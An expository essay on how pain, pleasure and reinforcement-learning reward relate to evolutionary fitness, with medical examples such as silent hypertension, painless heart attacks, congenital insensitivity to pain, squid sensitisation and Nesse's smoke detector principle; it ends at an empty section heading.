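# Why pain and pleasure only roughly track survival, and how agents learn to judge better

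## Fitness, reward and value: three different quantities

Animals inherit signals that discourage or encourage behaviour, such as pain and the pleasure of a sweet taste. On the whole, these signals steer an animal towards surviving and reproducing, but they measure neither. Untreated high blood pressure can kill a person without ever causing pain. Surgery to remove an inflamed appendix hurts for days but can save the patient's life.

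*Fitness* is an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations, and natural selection favours inherited traits that raise it. An *innate reward signal* is a bodily evaluation, fixed by inheritance, that reinforces or discourages what the animal is doing now. *Learned value* is an animal's or machine's estimate, from experience or planning, of the total reward still to come. These quantities can diverge, as they do for the appendix patient. The operation improves the patient's chances of living and having children, but the wound hurts. The patient consents anyway because the months after recovery look better than the alternative. The difference between what the innate signal favours (avoiding surgery) and what would increase fitness is the *fitness gap*.

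### Survival is only part of fitness

Selection favours a longer life only when it increases reproduction. Most Pacific salmon stop eating when they enter fresh water, swim upriver, spawn once and die soon afterwards. A salmon that stayed in the ocean might outlive the others, but it would leave no descendants to inherit any genes that disposed it to stay.

The psychologist Donald Campbell (1975), in *The Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution*, used the genetics of his day to explain which sacrifices selection can favour. Parents that risk themselves for their offspring protect carriers of their own genes. Siblings share half their genes, so selection usually favours mutual defence among them too, but it rarely favours sacrifice for cousins. Soldier termites are the extreme case because they are sterile. A soldier that flees leaves no more offspring than one that fights and dies,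 but soldiers that fight improve the queen's chances of reproducing. Fitness for such animals therefore has to include the genes that relatives pass on.

So an animal's willingness to suffer harm doesn't prove that its signals have failed. Pacific salmon, for example, usually die after spawning, so signals that always favored their own survival could keep them from reproducing.

### Reward, discounting and value

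A reinforcement learner is an agent that tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total it collects over time. The number is the *reward*, and the rule that assigns it is the *reward function*. In artificial intelligence, an engineer writes this rule. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) write in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that, for animals, researchers ultimately trace its source to evolution.

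Rewards arrive at different times, so the learner needs a way to add them up. The usual one is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward received t steps from now, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts for 7.29 now.

The choice of γ can reverse a decision. Suppose eating a berry gives a reward of 1 immediately and cramps worth −10 ten steps later, while leaving it gives 0. At γ = 0.9, the cramps count for about −3.5 and the total is about −2.5, so the agent should leave the berry. At γ = 0.7, the cramps count for only about −0.3 and the total is about +0.7, so the agent should eat it. Both agents face the same rewards and may predict them equally well.

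The learned value of a situation is the agent's estimate of the average return from that point on. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues match reward to what psychologists call primary reward, which works through processes that evolution hard-wired because they mattered to reproduction. They match value to secondary reward, the appeal a thing acquires because it predicts primary reward. Fitness, in their framework, is a separate function that scores the whole history of an agent's dealings with its environment, while the agent learns from its reward function.

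Psychologists can distinguish innate rewards from learned ones because a learned reward loses its power unless the primary reward keeps following it. The opportunity to explore kept its power without any such pairing. Under some conditions, hungry rats chose to explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and rats crossed an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much of an association. These findings conflict with Clark Hull's influential theory that animals work to reduce bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, and that everything else they seek has become attractive by association. Singh and colleagues conclude that the motive to explore is built in. If they are right, innate reward extends well beyond food and injury, to activities that are only indirectly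 connected with reproduction.

"Reward" in this sense is an internal signal defined by its function. In ordinary speech a slice of cake is a reward, but here the reward is the signal that eating the cake sets off, which is weaker in someone who has just had dinner. The definition does not require any experience. A bacterium changes direction when it senses a falling concentration of food, and we can call that an evaluation without deciding whether the bacterium experiences anything. The same is true of a fish or a computer program.

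Hamidi and Deacon doubt that a single number can represent an animal's motives, because bodily variables have lethal limits, which make a drive more like a condition to satisfy than a quantity to maximize. They accept that a fixed formula can combine several drives, such as hunger, thirst and temperature, into one score. Suppose an animal must gather as much food as it can while keeping its average daily risk of capture at or below 1 per cent. If foraging carries a risk of 2 per cent and hiding carries none, the best plan is to forage half the time. Now suppose foraging earns the reward *a* and hiding earns the reward *b*. An animal that forages with probability *p* earns *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average. This is greatest at *p* = 1 if *a* is larger and at *p* = 0 if *b* is larger. If they are equal, every *p* does equally well, so no choice of *a* and *b* makes foraging half the time the single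 best plan.

The arithmetic is correct, but how widely it applies depends on what the reward can respond to. An animal that kept track of yesterday's risk could alternate between foraging and hiding. A reward that was high for foraging after a day in hiding, and low for foraging two days in a row, would teach it to do so. The single number rₜ simplifies real bodies, but the simplification is acceptable as long as rₜ can vary with the body's state.

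### Campbell's vicarious selectors

Natural selection can remove bad behaviour without any signal, by removing the animals that behave badly. Campbell used the term *vicarious selector* for an internal test that rejects an action before it can kill the animal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) illustrates the idea with an animal that bites into a berry, tastes the bitterness and spits it out. Without the taste, the animal might have swallowed a poison and died, and selection would have favoured animals that happened to avoid such berries over many generations. Taste lets a single animal reject the berry within a second, without the many deaths that selection would otherwise require.

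The bitterness is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim, as an exam mark does for understanding.

In a paper published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), Campbell wrote that vicarious processes "short-cut selection by the life and death of genetic variants". Two parts of a claim he first made in 1960, and reprinted there, bear on pain and pleasure. The first is that the shortcuts are themselves products of blind variation and selection, so any information they contain about the world comes from selection in earlier generations. The second is that each shortcut still involves trial and error at some level. An animal still samples unfamiliar berries, for example, but a bad one now usually causes a nasty taste rather than death. Campbell's own chief example in the paper was vision. The preface to the same issue quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd,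 who apply the scheme to reward and punishment. They say selection has arranged these so that learning "normally" favours behaviour useful for survival and reproduction, which allows for exceptions.

Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, argue that an animal needs the stand-in because it cannot respond to survival itself. A system that adjusts its behaviour to keep going needs feedback on how well it is doing, but once it has ceased to exist it can no longer receive any. The feedback therefore has to come from something that tends to go wrong earlier, such as a drop in blood sugar or a tear in the skin. This seems to me the firmest part of the theory, because it holds for any mortal learner, whatever its chemistry.

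The argument borrows nothing from the chemistry of living things, and it holds for any learner that can cease to exist.

Another reason for the stand-in is speed, which also causes some of its errors. Heylighen and Joslyn (1992), in *Vicarious Selectors*, observe that a model is necessarily simpler than the environment it represents, which is why it can predict events before they happen. Analysing every compound in a berry would take the tongue too long. A few receptors for common bitter compounds respond at once, but they miss poisons that do not taste bitter. Heylighen gives the example of a sweet, poisonous fruit.

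He expects selection to weed out animals that make such mistakes systematically, and he describes how evolution has added more far-sighted selectors to the early ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, but an animal that can imagine the pain when it sees the bush can avoid touching it. Selection takes generations, though, and works only on dangers that recur, so a rare or new poison can go on tasting sweet for a very long time. Campbell (1975), in *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, warned that whatever wisdom evolution produces is about past worlds, and that an adaptation may become harmful once the world has changed.

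In *The Organization of Knowledge*, Christensen and Hooker (1999) object that Campbell never explained what makes one thing a vicar, or stand-in, for another. They propose looking for the answer in how the stand-in regulates behaviour and internal state. The objection is fair, because bitterness is correlated with many things besides poison, and correlation alone does not settle which of them it stands for. We can compare a signal with fitness without settling this, as long as we know what triggers the signal, what the animal then does, and how that affects its descendants.

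### Why at least one evaluator must be innate

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin wrote that organisms repeat movements whose results are "pleasure-giving and beneficial". Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that the two adjectives are not equivalent. Pleasure is not a feature of the physical environment, so a species has to evolve the tendency to feel it in conditions that happen to be good for reproduction. Under Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", from 1898, animals repeat what leads to satisfying states of affairs, but the law likewise doesn't explain what makes a state satisfying.

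Learning alone cannot fill this gap. To learn is to keep some changes in behaviour and drop others, and something has to evaluate those changes. If the animal learned that evaluator too, another evaluator must have guided the earlier learning, and so on. An animal has a finite past, so the chain has to end in at least one evaluator that it did not learn. Even if two evaluators trained each other, each would still need a setting to start from. In an artificial learner, the chain ends in the reward function that a designer or a search process supplies.

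The regress argument establishes that an innate evaluator exists, but not how good it is. To address this, Batali and Grundy appeal to natural selection. An animal whose evaluator favours harmful actions will tend to perform them, and so will be less likely to pass on its genes, including those that built the evaluator. Selection therefore favours accurate evaluators but does not guarantee them. For behaviour to be adaptive, Batali and Grundy require only that evaluations be "at least somewhat correlated" with the real consequences for fitness.

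### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences

Because the correlation is imperfect, the innate signal can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The columns below show whether an event affects fitness, and the rows show whether the signal responds.

| | Real harm or benefit | No harm or benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | Hit: a burn hurts | False alarm: a harmless leaf tastes bitter |
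| **No signal** | Miss: high blood pressure causes no pain | Correct silence: a sleeve brushes the arm and nothing hurts |

The table leaves out how strong the pain or pleasure is. A faint ache from a dangerous infection would count as a hit, though it might be too weak to change what the animal does.

Some events also need more than one entry because they involve more than one benefit or harm. The sugar in Heylighen's poisonous fruit is a real benefit, so the sweetness is a hit, but the poison is a miss. In the appendix operation, the pain is a hit because the surgeon has cut living tissue. The benefit is a miss because no pleasure accompanies the removal of an organ that was about to burst.

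## Deaths that do not hurt and treatments that do

### How injury becomes pain

The appendix patient's wound hurts because the scalpel sets off *nociceptors*, nerve cells whose endings respond to damage or to conditions that are about to cause it. These endings lie in the skin, muscles, joints and many internal organs, and carry proteins that open in response to particular triggers, such as strong heat, hard pressure or an irritating chemical. Injured cells also leak chemicals, and nearby immune cells release more. Some of these chemicals set off nociceptors directly, while others make them respond more easily, which is why sunburnt skin hurts under a warm shower.

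When one of these proteins opens, charged particles flow into the nerve ending and change its voltage. If the change is large enough, the cell fires and impulses travel to the spinal cord. Some of the nerve cells there signal the muscles to pull the limb away. Other nerve fibres carry the signal to the brain, and the person feels pain.

The withdrawal reflex does not need the brain. *Identification of molecular nociceptors in Octopus vulgaris* describes experiments in which a severed octopus arm pulled back from acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. A living octopus also grooms and hides the affected arm, and those behaviors seem to require the central brain. Nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, occurs in nearly all animals except sponges, and the paper attributes this to its value for survival.

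The brain also changes the signal. Attention, emotion and memories of earlier injuries can strengthen or weaken it at the first relay in the spinal cord, before it reaches the brain. *Pain: Behavioural expression and response in an evolutionary framework* points out that an animal under attack would be disabled if it felt the full pain of its wounds. A footballer may finish a match with a broken toe and notice it only in the changing room.

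Nociceptors respond to only a few kinds of event, no matter how much the brain adjusts their signals. Even a very dangerous condition usually causes no pain if it produces none of these events near a nociceptor.

### High blood pressure, tumours and radiation

High blood pressure, or hypertension, is the most common example. About 1.4 billion adults aged 30 to 79 had it in 2024, a third of that age group, according to the World Health Organization's *Global report on hypertension 2025*. About 600 million of them had not been diagnosed. The condition is "nearly always asymptomatic", and the first sign may be a stroke or a heart attack.

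WHO attributes 11 million deaths in 2021 to high blood pressure, 16 per cent of all deaths in the world. The total includes people whom doctors would not have diagnosed with hypertension. Doctors diagnose it when the peak pressure at each heartbeat reaches 140 millimetres of mercury or the pressure between beats reaches 90, but WHO counts the extra deaths at any peak pressure above about 110 to 115, the range where the risk is lowest.

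Stretch sensors in the aorta and the arteries of the neck measure blood pressure at every heartbeat, and reflexes correct sudden changes, such as the drop when a person stands up. But evolution has not connected these sensors to an innate reward signal, so they do not cause pain. If pressure stays high, the sensors adjust until the reflexes hold it around the new level.

Age may be part of the reason. High blood pressure accounts for 11 per cent of deaths before the age of 70 and 21 per cent of later ones, when most people have finished having children. A death at 75 usually reduces fitness less than a death at 25. But age cannot be the whole explanation, because high blood pressure in pregnancy is a major cause of maternal death. Some of the risk factors WHO lists, including tobacco, industrially produced fats and too much salt, are also new, so selection has had few generations to act on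 them.

Early tumours usually go unnoticed for a different reason. A tumour starts from a single cell, and at first its growth involves no heat, no hard pressure and little damage to surrounding tissue. Pain tends to begin when the tumour presses on a nerve, blocks a duct or erodes bone. The covering of the liver has pain endings but the interior does not, so a tumour deep inside can grow large before it hurts. Brain tissue has no pain endings, so surgeons can operate on it while the patient talks to them. Screening programmes for breast and bowel cancer invite people who feel well because feeling well is poor evidence that they have no tumour.

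Ionising radiation, such as X-rays and the rays from radium, damages DNA, and people have no sense organ for it. In the early twentieth century, women who painted watch dials with radium paint swallowed some of it without feeling any harm. Some of them later developed very painful bone disease, but the pain came too late for them to avoid the exposure. Natural radiation is weak in most places, so our ancestors would have gained little from sensing it.

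### Heart attacks that go unrecognised

The heart does have nociceptors. In a heart attack, or myocardial infarction, part of the heart muscle dies for lack of blood, and most patients feel pain or discomfort in the chest. Yet the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), a joint document from European and American heart societies, reports that scans of people over 70 in the general population show that about one in five has had a heart attack that nobody recognised. Most of these were small. Scans of symptom-free people with an average age of 50 found unrecognised heart attacks in 3 per cent.

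*Unrecognized myocardial infarctions assessed by cardiovascular magnetic resonance* gives an older estimate that 22 to 44 per cent of all heart attacks go unrecognised. This is compatible with the newer figures because it is a proportion of heart attacks, while the scans give a proportion of people. Doctors also used to find old heart attacks mainly from recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which miss many of the small scars that a scan shows.

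The name "silent" heart attack can be misleading, because many patients later remember symptoms they had not thought serious, and some went to a doctor who missed the diagnosis. The pain may appear in the jaw, arm or back, and some people have only breathlessness or nausea. Heart attacks without chest pain are more common in older people and in people with diabetes, which can damage nerves. People also differ in how easily they feel pain. In a test using painful cold, people who had had an unrecognised heart attack were less sensitive than those whose doctors had diagnosed the attack at the time.

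Even when there is pain, its strength is a poor guide. The *Fifth Universal Definition* notes that the severity of symptoms does not help distinguish a heart attack from the many other causes of chest pain.

Patients without chest pain tend to be diagnosed later, and more of them die in hospital. They are also older on average and more often diabetic, so the delay may not account for the whole difference. *Silent Myocardial Ischemia* describes an analysis of two large American studies that followed people over time. The rate of sudden cardiac death was 2.65 times the usual rate after a silent heart attack and 3.99 times after a recognised one. In a later study, adding silent heart attacks to a standard risk calculation barely improved its predictions. A silent heart attack is therefore a sign of danger, but doctors may already see much of that danger in the patient's age, blood pressure and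 other risk factors.

### Low oxygen and the urge to breathe

The discomfort of holding your breath comes mostly from a build-up of carbon dioxide, the waste gas that the lungs remove from the blood, rather than from a lack of oxygen. In the early twentieth century, the physiologists John Scott Haldane and John Gillies Priestley showed that breathing normally depends almost entirely on carbon dioxide. *Hypoxia-inducible factor 2α* recounts that even a small rise in carbon dioxide made people breathe much harder. A severe lack of oxygen also increased breathing.

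On the ground, carbon dioxide is a good proxy for lack of oxygen. The body uses oxygen and produces carbon dioxide at the same time, so if breathing slows, oxygen falls and carbon dioxide rises. An animal that responds strongly to either change will usually be safe.

At high altitude, each breath brings in less oxygen, but the lungs go on removing carbon dioxide, so the body can run short of oxygen without carbon dioxide building up. Larry Boshers, who taught pilots for the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns in *Beware of Hypoxia* that the body lacks "an effective warning system" for this shortage. The signs come on gradually, and lack of oxygen impairs the judgement that a pilot needs to notice them.

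The agency therefore offers pilots supervised training in an altitude chamber. The signs vary from person to person but stay much the same throughout a pilot's career, so a pilot who has learned to recognise a particular kind of light-headedness can put on an oxygen mask and descend. The training teaches pilots to treat a vague sensation as a warning, which they would not do by instinct.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors also saw some patients who had very little oxygen in their blood but hardly felt breathless, which the press called "happy hypoxia". *Happy or Silent Hypoxia in COVID-19* (Akoumianaki, Vaporidi and colleagues, 2021) argues that ordinary physiology is enough to explain it, though some researchers had suggested that the virus had invaded the brain. Low oxygen stimulates breathing only weakly, especially in older people and people with type 2 diabetes. The extra breathing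 it does cause lowers carbon dioxide, which weakens the stimulus further. As long as the lungs still expand easily, patients can take in as much air as the brain's breathing centre signals for, and they feel little discomfort. Severe breathlessness may begin later, if the lungs stiffen and the same effort moves less air.

This explanation is based on earlier experiments with healthy volunteers and a mathematical model of breathing, without new measurements from COVID-19 patients. But it fits the fact that patients with other lung diseases can also have low oxygen without breathlessness, which an explanation specific to the virus would not predict.

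### People born without pain

If pain protects people, those who never feel it should come to more harm. A few people inherit this condition, called congenital insensitivity to pain. The first published report, from 1932, described a person who apparently felt no pain except headaches.

Geneticists have since traced the condition to several genes. One of them, *SCN9A*, codes for a channel called Nav1.7, which amplifies small voltage changes in nociceptors. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* explains that people with two faulty copies do not feel pain, although they may still have normal touch and know where their limbs are. Many also cannot smell. Another gene, *NTRK1*, codes for a receptor that responds to nerve growth factor, a protein that nociceptors need in order to develop. People with two faulty copies of this gene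 cannot feel pain or sweat.

The genetic study *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl with faulty copies of *SCN9A*. Her parents became concerned when she was six months old, because she bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the injuries. She later bit her tongue until it ulcerated and scraped her feet raw while learning to walk. At four she broke a bone in her foot. She did not seem to be in pain, so doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and did not X-ray the foot until weeks later.

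By the age of five she had stopped biting her fingers, because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. The sight of blood also upset her. She had begun to use other signs of injury in place of pain, though blood would not have alerted her to the broken bone.

Her injuries are typical. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* lists burns, fractures and bitten tongues and fingers, and concludes that these injuries help to shorten affected children's lives. *Post-operative analgesic regime in a patient with congenital indifference to pain* also reports wounds that heal badly because of repeated infections.

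These cases are good evidence that pain prevents injuries, but we cannot reliably estimate from them how many deaths it prevents, because there are too few patients and the genes affect more than pain. A child who cannot sweat may die of overheating, and one who cannot smell may not notice smoke or spoiled food.

Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024), in a case report also titled *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, write that patients can live longer with careful medical attention. The woman in *Case Report: Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* was 37 and had given birth. As a child she had injured her eyes and tongue, burned herself and broken bones, but none of the fractures was serious. A child with the same genes ten thousand years ago would have had no X-rays or antibiotics to help with such injuries.

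### Injured squid and their predators

An experiment can remove the signal without changing an animal's genes. In *Nociceptive Sensitization Reduces Predation Risk*, Crook, Dickson and colleagues (2014) did this with longfin inshore squid. They cut the tip off one arm, a minor injury that is common in the wild. This injury leaves a squid *sensitised*, meaning it responds more readily to possible threats. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* describes an earlier experiment in which squid were still quicker to jet away or release ink two days after an arm injury. They reacted more strongly to a touch anywhere on the body, and even to an approaching object.

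A local anaesthetic at the time of the injury prevents this sensitisation. *Pain's Benefit to Squid May Hold Clues to Chronic Human Pain* (Lee, 2014) describes an experiment with 20 injured squid, 16 injured under anaesthetic, 20 uninjured, and 16 uninjured but anaesthetised. Six hours after the injury, both injured groups swam normally. The researchers then added black sea bass, which hunt squid in the wild, to the water.

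The fish noticed and chased injured squid from further away, whether or not the squid had received the anaesthetic. Injured squid whose nociceptors had responded to the injury began to defend themselves earlier. About 45 per cent of them survived, compared with fewer than 25 per cent of the squid injured under anaesthetic. In *Squid nociception helps them beat their predators* (2014), the biologist Zen Faulkes reads the paper's main graph as showing that about 75 per cent of the uninjured squid escaped.

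Sensitised squid survived about twice as often as squid that were injured under anaesthetic and did not become sensitised. They still died more often than uninjured squid because the injury itself attracted the fish, so comparing only those two groups could make sensitisation look harmful. The anaesthetic did not reduce the survival of uninjured squid, so a lingering effect of the drug is unlikely to explain the difference between the injured groups.

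Each group had only 16 to 20 squid, so a few more deaths or escapes would have changed these percentages considerably. Crook and colleagues also describe survival as Darwinian fitness, but they recorded encounters with only one kind of predator and did not count offspring. A squid that startles easily may lose time for feeding and mating, which a short trial cannot measure. The experiment also does not establish that squid feel pain.

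Other species react to injury in similar ways. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* describes injured caterpillars that defended themselves at a lighter touch, fruit flies that fled from heat at a lower temperature, and mice that kept further away from the smell of a predator's urine. These findings make it more likely that sensitisation is useful beyond squid, but of these experiments, only the one on squid shows that more animals survived with sensitisation. The others show only changes in behaviour.

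### Treatments that hurt

A human patient may be better off after losing part of the body, whereas a squid that loses part of an arm is only worse off. In August 1810 the novelist Frances Burney noticed a small pain in one breast. It grew over the following weeks, but it was heavy rather than sharp and did not worry her. Her husband had to press her to see a surgeon. On 30 September 1811, in Paris, a team led by Napoleon's surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey removed the breast. Burney had only a glass of wine cordial beforehand, because general anaesthesia did not come into use until the 1840s.

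She described the operation in a long letter to her sister Esther. She screamed throughout the first incision, and for months afterwards she could hardly speak of the operation without reliving it. She lived until 1840. The operation caused the worst pain of her life, far worse than the dull ache from the growth that her surgeons thought would kill her.

As in the appendix operation, Burney's pain correctly signalled the fresh wound but not any later benefit. The wound was dangerous, since many surgical patients of the period died of infection. It is uncertain whether she benefited from the operation. Her surgeons believed she had cancer, but nobody can now confirm the diagnosis, and her long survival leaves room for doubt.

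Wound care causes the same conflict on a smaller scale. Cleaning a burn or setting a broken bone presses on tissue that inflammation has made more sensitive. This sensitivity normally protects the wound by making the patient keep still and stop others from touching it, but the same response gets in the way when a nurse has to remove dirt or dead tissue.

A vaccination needle causes a small injury, and the arm may ache the next day because the immune system is responding to the vaccine. The ache feels like harm, but it comes from part of the process that will protect the person later. The British girl born without pain had shown no discomfort at her vaccinations. Her inability to feel pain let her injure her fingers, but it also spared her the unpleasant part of a treatment that was good for her.

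Chemotherapy drugs kill cells that divide rapidly, including many tumour cells but also healthy cells in the mouth and gut, so patients can develop painful sores. Many of the drugs also cause nausea. Part of the brainstem responds to toxins in the blood and can trigger vomiting, which helps an animal that has just eaten a poisonous plant. The nausea is a hit, in the sense of the earlier table, because the drug is toxic. But vomiting cannot remove a drug that entered through a vein, and the nausea does not lessen when the tumour shrinks.

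### A missing detector or a short time horizon

The innate pain signal fails to match the patient's interests in both silent diseases and painful treatments, but for different reasons. High blood pressure damages the arteries while the person still feels well, because the body has no nerve that hurts when average pressure stays too high. Such a nerve would fix the problem, and it would only have to respond to the body's present state.

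A vaccine may prevent an infection next winter. A more sensitive nerve in the arm would not detect this benefit, because there is no infection to detect on the day of the injection. Pain responds to the body's condition now and leaves out most of what will follow.

A short horizon does not always produce an error. Ripe fruit tastes good at once, even though its energy becomes available only after digestion. Sweetness has accompanied energy for so many generations that selection could make the taste pleasant. By contrast, a deep cut meant blood loss and infection for nearly all of our ancestors, and effective surgery is too recent to have changed how a cut feels.

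The two causes call for different remedies. Instruments such as blood-pressure cuffs, finger oximeters and radiation badges can replace a missing detector by giving people a reading of something they cannot feel. To accept a painful treatment, a patient needs a prediction of what will happen with and without it, and a way to weigh that prediction against the pain.

In 2024 about 800 million adults knew from a measurement that they had high blood pressure, but 160 million of them were not taking medicine, and another 310 million were taking it without bringing their pressure under control. Much of this is due to lack of money and supply problems. WHO found that all five essential types of medicine were generally available in only 28 per cent of low-income countries. But even where the tablets are free, a patient who felt well before taking them will usually feel no better afterwards, and the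 stroke they might prevent could be twenty years away.

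## Pain without injury and pleasure without benefit

High blood pressure can damage a person's arteries for years without hurting. The opposite error, pain without injury, is more familiar. In 1995 the *British Medical Journal* described a builder who had jumped down onto a 15-centimetre nail. The nail went through his boot, and moving it even slightly hurt so much that the doctors sedated him before pulling it out. When they took off the boot, they found that the nail had passed between his toes without injuring his foot.

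The pain was a false alarm, but a reasonable one, because a long nail sticking out of a boot has usually pierced the foot, and moving would make the wound worse.

### The smoke detector principle

A kitchen smoke detector goes off for burnt toast much more often than for a fire. People put up with this because a false alarm wastes a minute, while a missed fire could kill them. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applies the same reasoning to pain, vomiting, coughing and anxiety. He explains that these defences usually do much less harm than they can prevent, so selection should favour bodies that often respond when there is no danger.

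Suppose an animal hears a rustle that might come from a predator. Running away costs *C* in energy and lost feeding time, whether or not a predator is there. If the animal stays and there is a predator, it loses *H* on average. Let *p* be the probability of a predator, and assume that an animal that runs always escapes. Staying then costs *pH* on average and running costs *C*, so running is the better choice when

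*C* < *pH*, or *p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose running uses 200 calories and an attack does as much harm as losing 20,000. *C*/*H* is then 0.01, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent. If it hears 100 noises that each carry a chance of exactly 1 per cent, running from all of them uses 20,000 calories. Staying put every time does equal harm on average, because on average one of the noises will come from a predator. If the chance is any higher, running is better. At the threshold, an average of 99 in every 100 flights are false alarms, but an animal that can't tell these noises apart has no better policy.

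Few defences work every time. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of short "laws" by scientists, Nesse gives a more general rule that a defence is worthwhile when it reduces the expected harm by more than the harm it causes. If running prevented only half of the harm, it would save 10,000 calories per predator, and the chance of a predator needed to justify running would rise to 2 per cent.

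The figure of 99 false alarms in 100 holds only for noises right at the threshold for fleeing, though Nesse applies it to all of an animal's responses. A loud crash is much more likely to come from a predator, so an animal that runs from it is right more often. The overall share of false alarms depends on how common predators are and how different they sound from harmless animals.

Suppose the calorie figures are the same as before and one noise in every 100 comes from a predator. The loudness of predators' noises follows a bell curve, and so does the loudness of harmless animals' noises, with the same spread but an average two standard deviations lower. The animal then does best by running from any noise louder than the midpoint between the two averages. It runs from 84 per cent of predators and only 16 per cent of harmless noises, but harmless noises are so common that 95 per cent of its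 flights are still false alarms. With this policy it loses about 65 calories per noise on average, compared with 200 if it always ran or never ran.

In the cases Nesse works through in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), false alarms make up between 37 and 89 per cent of all responses. Better information lowers this share, which falls from 89 to 65 per cent in one case when he doubles the distance between the two averages.

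Pain, unlike running away, comes in degrees. For a defence of this kind, Nesse adds the harm done by the defence itself, which rises steadily with its strength, to the harm it fails to prevent, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. In his main example, total harm is lowest at a strength of about 4.4 units. A response three units too weak raises the total by about 70 per cent, but one three units too strong raises it by only about 14 per cent. If a body cannot match pain exactly to an injury, it is therefore better to err towards too much pain. Erring towards too weak a response is better when an excess is itself dangerous, as with a very high fever, which can cause seizures.

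The harm from false alarms still adds up. Marks and Nesse (1994), in *Fear and Fitness*, give the example of a grazing deer that lifts its head every few seconds to look for predators and so has less time to eat, mate and care for its young. The principle predicts that false alarms will be common but not how common, so an unwelcome pain is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it. Predicting how common they will be would require measurements of *C*, *H* and the two curves in a real animal, and Nesse could find no such data on the curves for any biological defence.

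### When the threshold slips

Some false alarms are malfunctions. An amputee may feel burning pain in a foot that a surgeon removed years ago. Nothing the person does can protect that foot, so *H* is zero and no sacrifice to protect it is worthwhile. The builder's alarm came from a reasonable threshold and poor information, but better information does not help the amputee, who already knows that the foot is gone.

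In *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective*, Nesse warns equally against treating every useless alarm as a disorder and looking for a hidden benefit in every disorder. He writes that the first mistake has led researchers to search for brain abnormalities that do not exist. In practice, a normal but useless alarm is hard to tell from a disorder because both feel the same to the patient.

A useful adjustment may also turn into a malfunction. An injured squid startles more easily and survives more encounters with predators as a result. Similarly, repeated pain is a sign that an animal has not been protecting itself well enough, and a lower pain threshold protects it better. But a lower threshold also makes further pain more likely, which can lower the threshold again. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, speculate that other mechanisms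 normally stop this spiral, and that chronic pain may develop when those mechanisms fail or drugs disrupt them. Nesse proposes a similar loop for panic disorder, in which a person reacts to a panic attack as if they had escaped a real predator, and so becomes more prone to another attack.

Painkillers offer a rough test of how much pain is necessary. Many people take them without coming to harm, which Nesse and Schulkin regard as evidence that much pain is unnecessary. But they also report that patients with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to wear out their joints faster. The test is also weak because modern patients can rest in bed and see a doctor. A drug that is safe for them might have been dangerous for a hunter who had to walk home on a sprained ankle.

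### Chronic pain and scans of the spine

*Chronic Pain and High-impact Chronic Pain in U.S. Adults, 2023* (Lucas and Sohi, 2024) reports that 24.3 per cent of American adults in a national household survey had been in pain on most days or every day for the past three months. For 8.5 per cent of adults, pain had also limited their life or work on most days. The figures for 2019 were 20.4 and 7.4 per cent. In 2023, chronic pain affected 12.3 per cent of adults under 30 and 36.0 per cent of those aged 65 or over.

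Some of this pain did signal ongoing tissue damage. The survey recorded how often people were in pain but not the cause, and many of the older respondents will have had arthritis or another disease that was still doing harm. Fewer than half of the adults selected took part, which adds some uncertainty. Still, the figures fit the expectation that too much pain will be far more common than too little. Congenital insensitivity to pain is so rare that doctors publish reports on single patients.

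Back pain is hard to trace to an injury. The discs between the bones of the spine dry out, bulge and crack with age, and these changes show up on a magnetic resonance scan. Many people with worn discs have no pain, so a worn disc on the scan of a patient with a sore back may not be the cause. *Systematic literature review of imaging features of spinal degeneration in asymptomatic populations* (2015) combined 33 imaging studies of 3,110 people without symptoms. The table gives its estimates for two ages.

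| Finding in people without pain | Age 20 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Disc degeneration | 37% | 96% |
| Disc bulge | 30% | 84% |
| Disc protrusion | 29% | 43% |
| Crack in the disc's outer ring | 19% | 29% |

Fit people can also have disc degeneration without back pain. *What happens to the lower lumbar spine after marathon running* describes scans of 28 people without back pain who were about to train for their first marathon. Seventeen (61 per cent) had some disc degeneration, which was mild in 12 of them.

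A worn disc makes back pain more likely, but it is a weak guide to any one patient's pain. Brinjikji, Diehn and colleagues (2015), in *MRI Findings of Disc Degeneration*, compared adults aged 50 or under with and without back pain. The odds of disc degeneration were about 2.2 times as high in those with pain, and bulges and protrusions were also more common. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic evidence in suspected discogenic low back pain*, add that pain from the discs, the small joints of the spine and the joints of the pelvis overlaps so much that its location doesn't reliably identify the source.

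If a worn disc never causes trouble, the absence of pain is correct, as it is for grey hair, and is not a miss in the sense of the earlier table. *Physiological Ageing of the Lumbar Intervertebral Disc Based on Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (de Vries, Caelers and colleagues, 2025) reports that imaging cannot yet separate normal ageing of a disc from disease. Until it can, nobody can count how many painless worn discs are misses or how many painful backs are false alarms.

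### Sweetness without sugar

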